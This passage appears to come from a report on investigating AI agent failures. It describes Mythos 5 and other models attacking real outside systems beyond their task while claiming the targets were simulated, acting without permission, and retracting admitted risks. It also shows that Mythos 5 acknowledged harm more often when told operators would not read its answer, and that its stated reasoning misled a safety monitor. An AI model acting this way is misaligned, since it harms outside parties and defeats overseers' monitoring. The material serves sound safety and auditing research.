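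The answers also depended on how the question was worded. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question was described as a private note that the operators would not read. When the investigators asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. Anthropic concluded that at least one of the contradictory answers could not be an honest report of the model's beliefs. Alternatively, the model may have had no settled belief and formed a new judgement each time it was asked.

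Next, the investigators showed the tool outputs from the incident one at a time to fresh instances of Mythos 5 and asked whether each came from a real system. They said that 79% probably did, so the model could recognise signs of a real system. During the incident, however, its reasoning had clearly treated the evidence as real for only about 1% of actions. It had described the evidence as part of the simulation for 72% and ignored the question for 27%.

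But this comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The fresh instances had to answer a direct question and had not seen the instruction saying there was no internet access. A model with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence to change that view. Suppose it initially assigns a 1% probability to the internet being real, and each piece of evidence is ten times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. One piece raises the probability to 9%, two raise it to 50%, and three raise it to 91%. A model with a strong expectation can therefore reasonably dismiss the first few signs, but not hundreds, unless it thinks the simulation is good enough to fake them all.

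The investigators also examined the model's activations, the internal activity of its network. They used a natural-language autoencoder to turn this activity into written descriptions. Of the 234 actions for which the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, 44 had a description suggesting that it was real. Using another tool, the investigators found that activity associated with words such as "probably" was slightly more common in sentences that called the environment simulated than in comparison text. Anthropic treats both results as weak evidence, partly because the autoencoder can make things up. Even an accurate description may not reveal a hidden motive. If the model is writing an argument for continuing, a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarize that text.

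### Separating a false belief from disregard for harm

The most useful method was resampling, a form of counterfactual rerun. The investigators edited the evidence in the transcript and let the model continue from there. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt, stronger evidence that the internet was real should have made it attack less often.

They added the evidence just before the model committed to its plan. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. This result best distinguishes a false belief from disregard for harm, because the model's stated belief changed and its behaviour did not.

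However, Mythos 5 was not completely indifferent to whether the target was real. When the investigators added a line stating unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued the attack by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A substantial risk that the target was real had not deterred it, which fits Anthropic's word "recklessness".

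It is also unclear how much the edits changed the model's beliefs. When the investigators made the edits and then asked the model directly whether its actions might affect real people or systems, only 17% of answers acknowledged that they might, compared with 10% without the edits, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. These figures include runs from an earlier point, before the model had done anything harmful, which may explain part of the discrepancy. But if the direct question is the better measure of belief, the edits barely changed the model's beliefs, and its unchanged behaviour is weaker evidence of disregard.

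Resampling is also limited because it leaves the earlier part of the transcript in place. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when the investigators inserted it three turns earlier. Some of what looks like disregard for harm may therefore be a tendency to continue whatever the model was already doing.

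The same methods led to different verdicts on the three models:

| Model | What it said about its target | What reliably stopped the attack | Anthropic's main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It was simulated | An unambiguous statement that it was real | Ignored evidence and disregarded possible harm |
| Internal research model | It was simulated, until the model recognised a real company | A statement in its own reasoning that it was real | Interpreted mixed evidence in favour of continuing |
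| Opus 4.7 | It was real but part of the exercise | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Did not check whether it had permission |

The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and some of the evidence did point to a simulation. Even so, it treated only 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, compared with 66% for a fresh instance. Near the end, it recognised that a company it was attacking was real and stopped. That may have been luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of resampled runs. It stopped every time the investigators inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, and never when they inserted one that the internet was simulated.

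This model's behaviour therefore depended much more on what it believed, but its belief seems to have depended partly on its drive to finish the task. When the investigators showed it only unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, it left them alone but always began searching for other targets that might be simulated. When they told it that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up in every run within four turns of losing its original target, so the lack of that option was probably part of the cause.

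Opus 4.7 was correct that its target was real, so more evidence of this made little difference. It acted against the company in 69% of unedited runs and in 67% of runs with a record showing that the business was years old. Its false belief was that it had permission. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of the runs where the model still acted, it only read data. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75% of answers, but it always withdrew the claim when the investigators asked who had granted it. That follow-up question hinted at the right answer, so the effect of the notice is better evidence that the model was wrong about permission.

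Biased reasoning makes it harder to separate false beliefs from wrong objectives. Better information should correct an ordinary false belief, but an agent whose objective favours continuing may explain that information away. Anthropic found no single root cause of biased reasoning in its training of Mythos 5. The released version scored 4.1 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, while a version trained on a wider range of alignment tasks, including ones that rewarded the model for accepting failure, scored 2.8.

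### Replications and outside investigations

Anthropic then built simulated exercises that were impossible to solve within the rules and ran them 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%.

The difference is encouraging, but the rates may not carry over to real use. An automated tester was trying to bring out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. In every harmful run, the model also believed, correctly, that the situation was at least partly fake. The harmful action would look the same whether the model had correctly worked out that nobody could get hurt or was using the same excuse that Mythos 5 used on the real internet.

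Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, so that METR can conduct its own investigation of all four incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so for now the verdicts on these incidents come from Anthropic, which built the models. METR's October review of part of Anthropic's August risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is separate and used only that report.

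There is outside evidence on a similar incident from July 2026, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to a test at the UK AI Security Institute. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, whereas Anthropic's incidents resulted from a configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. The institute's researchers were still unsure in August how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

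The institute's researchers then recreated the test in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This supports the charge that the model disregarded harm, without relying on edited evidence. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers and recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

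### How well readers of transcripts identify causes

A model's explanation can mislead an automated reader as well as a human one. When Anthropic ran a monitor built from another Claude model on the incident transcripts, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the stated reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning would not always help. The monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it caused. It therefore makes sense to read a transcript both with and without the reasoning and investigate any large difference.

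Another way to check an explanation is to test whether it predicts what happens when the situation changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this check in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, applying it to unexpected behaviour found mostly in real user conversations. Their system samples 30 responses to a prompt and looks for odd behaviour. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each with an edited prompt, and a separate judge scores how well the results support the proposed explanation.

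In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although the first was not really the maximum. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses. The names had caused most of the errors, so the model's objective didn't need fixing. The causes were often hard to guess from the behaviour. In another case, a model helped an employee get around a safety review because of an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

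Karvonen and colleagues then gave AI readers a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some readers could also use one of three tools for examining the model's activations, including a natural-language autoencoder like Anthropic's. None of the tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. The tools often detected both the feature in the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

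That is a reason to give Anthropic's activation results little weight. Such tools can still be useful, since they have helped auditors find behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into models. But when an auditor can rerun the agent, testing an explanation is better than predicting the result, and a full investigation of this kind cost only about $1–2.

### Automated root-cause attribution

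Companies that run many agents can't investigate every failure by hand, so researchers have built systems that read a failed run and name the cause. For *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) first had people label 170 failed runs. The annotators looked for the earliest failure from which the agent never recovered, called the critical failure, and put it in one of nine categories. Each run took them 20 minutes or more. They agreed closely on a sample of 30 runs.

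AgentRx automates this. It writes checks based on the tool descriptions, any rules the agent must follow, and what has happened so far in the run. For example, if the agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available, a check recounts them from the shop's data. The system records every failed check with its evidence, and a language model uses this record to pick the critical step and its category. The table compares the best result for each measure with the result from a language model that read the run without the checks.

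| Type of task | Median steps per run | Correct step, without checks | Correct step, AgentRx | Correct category, without checks | Correct category, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 30.8% | 47.0% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 46.2% |
| Mixture from earlier benchmarks | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 59.3% |
| Cloud service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 58.7% | 65.9% |

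The checks helped, but AgentRx still named the wrong category for more than half of the failures in the two sets with the longest runs. On the retail tasks, always answering "under-specified user intent" would have been right 33.3% of the time, slightly more often than the language model was without the checks.

That category was the most common cause of failure on the retail tasks, yet the judge never identified it correctly in the versions for which Barke and colleagues give a breakdown. Missing information may leave little trace in the transcript if the agent doesn't notice the gap. In *HiL-Bench*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) found that agents often filled such gaps with confident assumptions. Four models succeeded on 86–91% of database tasks when given complete information, but on only 5–39% when they had to work out what to ask. Anyone who read only the failed runs could easily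 conclude that the models lacked ability.

The failed checks can also draw attention to a symptom instead of the cause. In one run, the agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a document and planned accordingly. Much later, a safety filter blocked the agent, and AgentRx identified the filter as the cause of the failure.

Long transcripts make this worse, because a judge may settle on a plausible cause before reading the important evidence. When an agent running on OpenAI models broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and found new evidence on each pass. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, from September 2026, therefore gives the judge three more turns after its initial answer, each with a prompt to challenge its conclusion and look for unexamined evidence.

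The researchers tested this on 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens. They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed diagnoses. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 0.471 to 0.608, but only to 0.479 when the prompt just asked it to reconsider, so most of the gain seems to have come from looking further. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 with either prompt, so reconsidering alone was enough for that model.

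On short transcripts from AgentRx, the extra turns lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy at finding the critical step from 31% to 24%, probably because it had already read everything and treated the repeated challenges as a sign that it was wrong. On a set of long transcripts, taking a majority vote of four independent readings lowered Opus 4.8's score from 0.482 to 0.430, while the extra search raised it to 0.543.

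The judge also tended to overlook faults in the test. On its first reading of the 50 runs, Opus 4.8 caught only 5% of the cases where the benchmark was broken. With one more turn, it caught 50%, with no false positives. An auditor who accepted the first diagnosis would have looked for faults in agents that had failed because of a broken test.

### Do the categories separate a wrong goal from a bad plan?

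Even a perfectly accurate judge can only choose from the categories it has. AgentRx usefully distinguishes making the wrong plan from departing from a correct one, but it doesn't clearly separate misunderstanding the goal from planning badly. Barke and colleagues define "intent–plan misalignment" in one place as misinterpreting the user's goal or constraints, and in another as forming the wrong plan from the correct intent.

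| What went wrong | AgentRx category |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the user's goal and planned for the wrong one | Intent–plan misalignment, by one definition |
| The agent understood the goal but made a bad plan | Intent–plan misalignment, by the other definition |
| The agent had a good plan but did not follow it | Instruction or plan adherence failure |
| The agent understood the user's goal but pursued a different one | No separate category |

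*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* sorts failures by whether the fault lies with the model, its surrounding software, the environment or the grader. Engineers can use these categories to decide which team should investigate, but all four rows of the table would come under "model".

An auditor who relies on these labels could choose the wrong repair. The label "intent–plan misalignment" could reasonably apply to both the delivery agent's detour and its shortcut, but better search would prevent the detour and make the shortcut more likely.

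Mythos 5's critical failure would be just as hard to classify. From the transcript, an auditor could label it as misinterpreting a tool's output, because the model treated a real system as simulated, or as failing to follow instructions, because it went beyond its task. Neither label would show that the model often carried on after acknowledging that its target might be real. Anthropic learned that by changing the evidence and running the model again.
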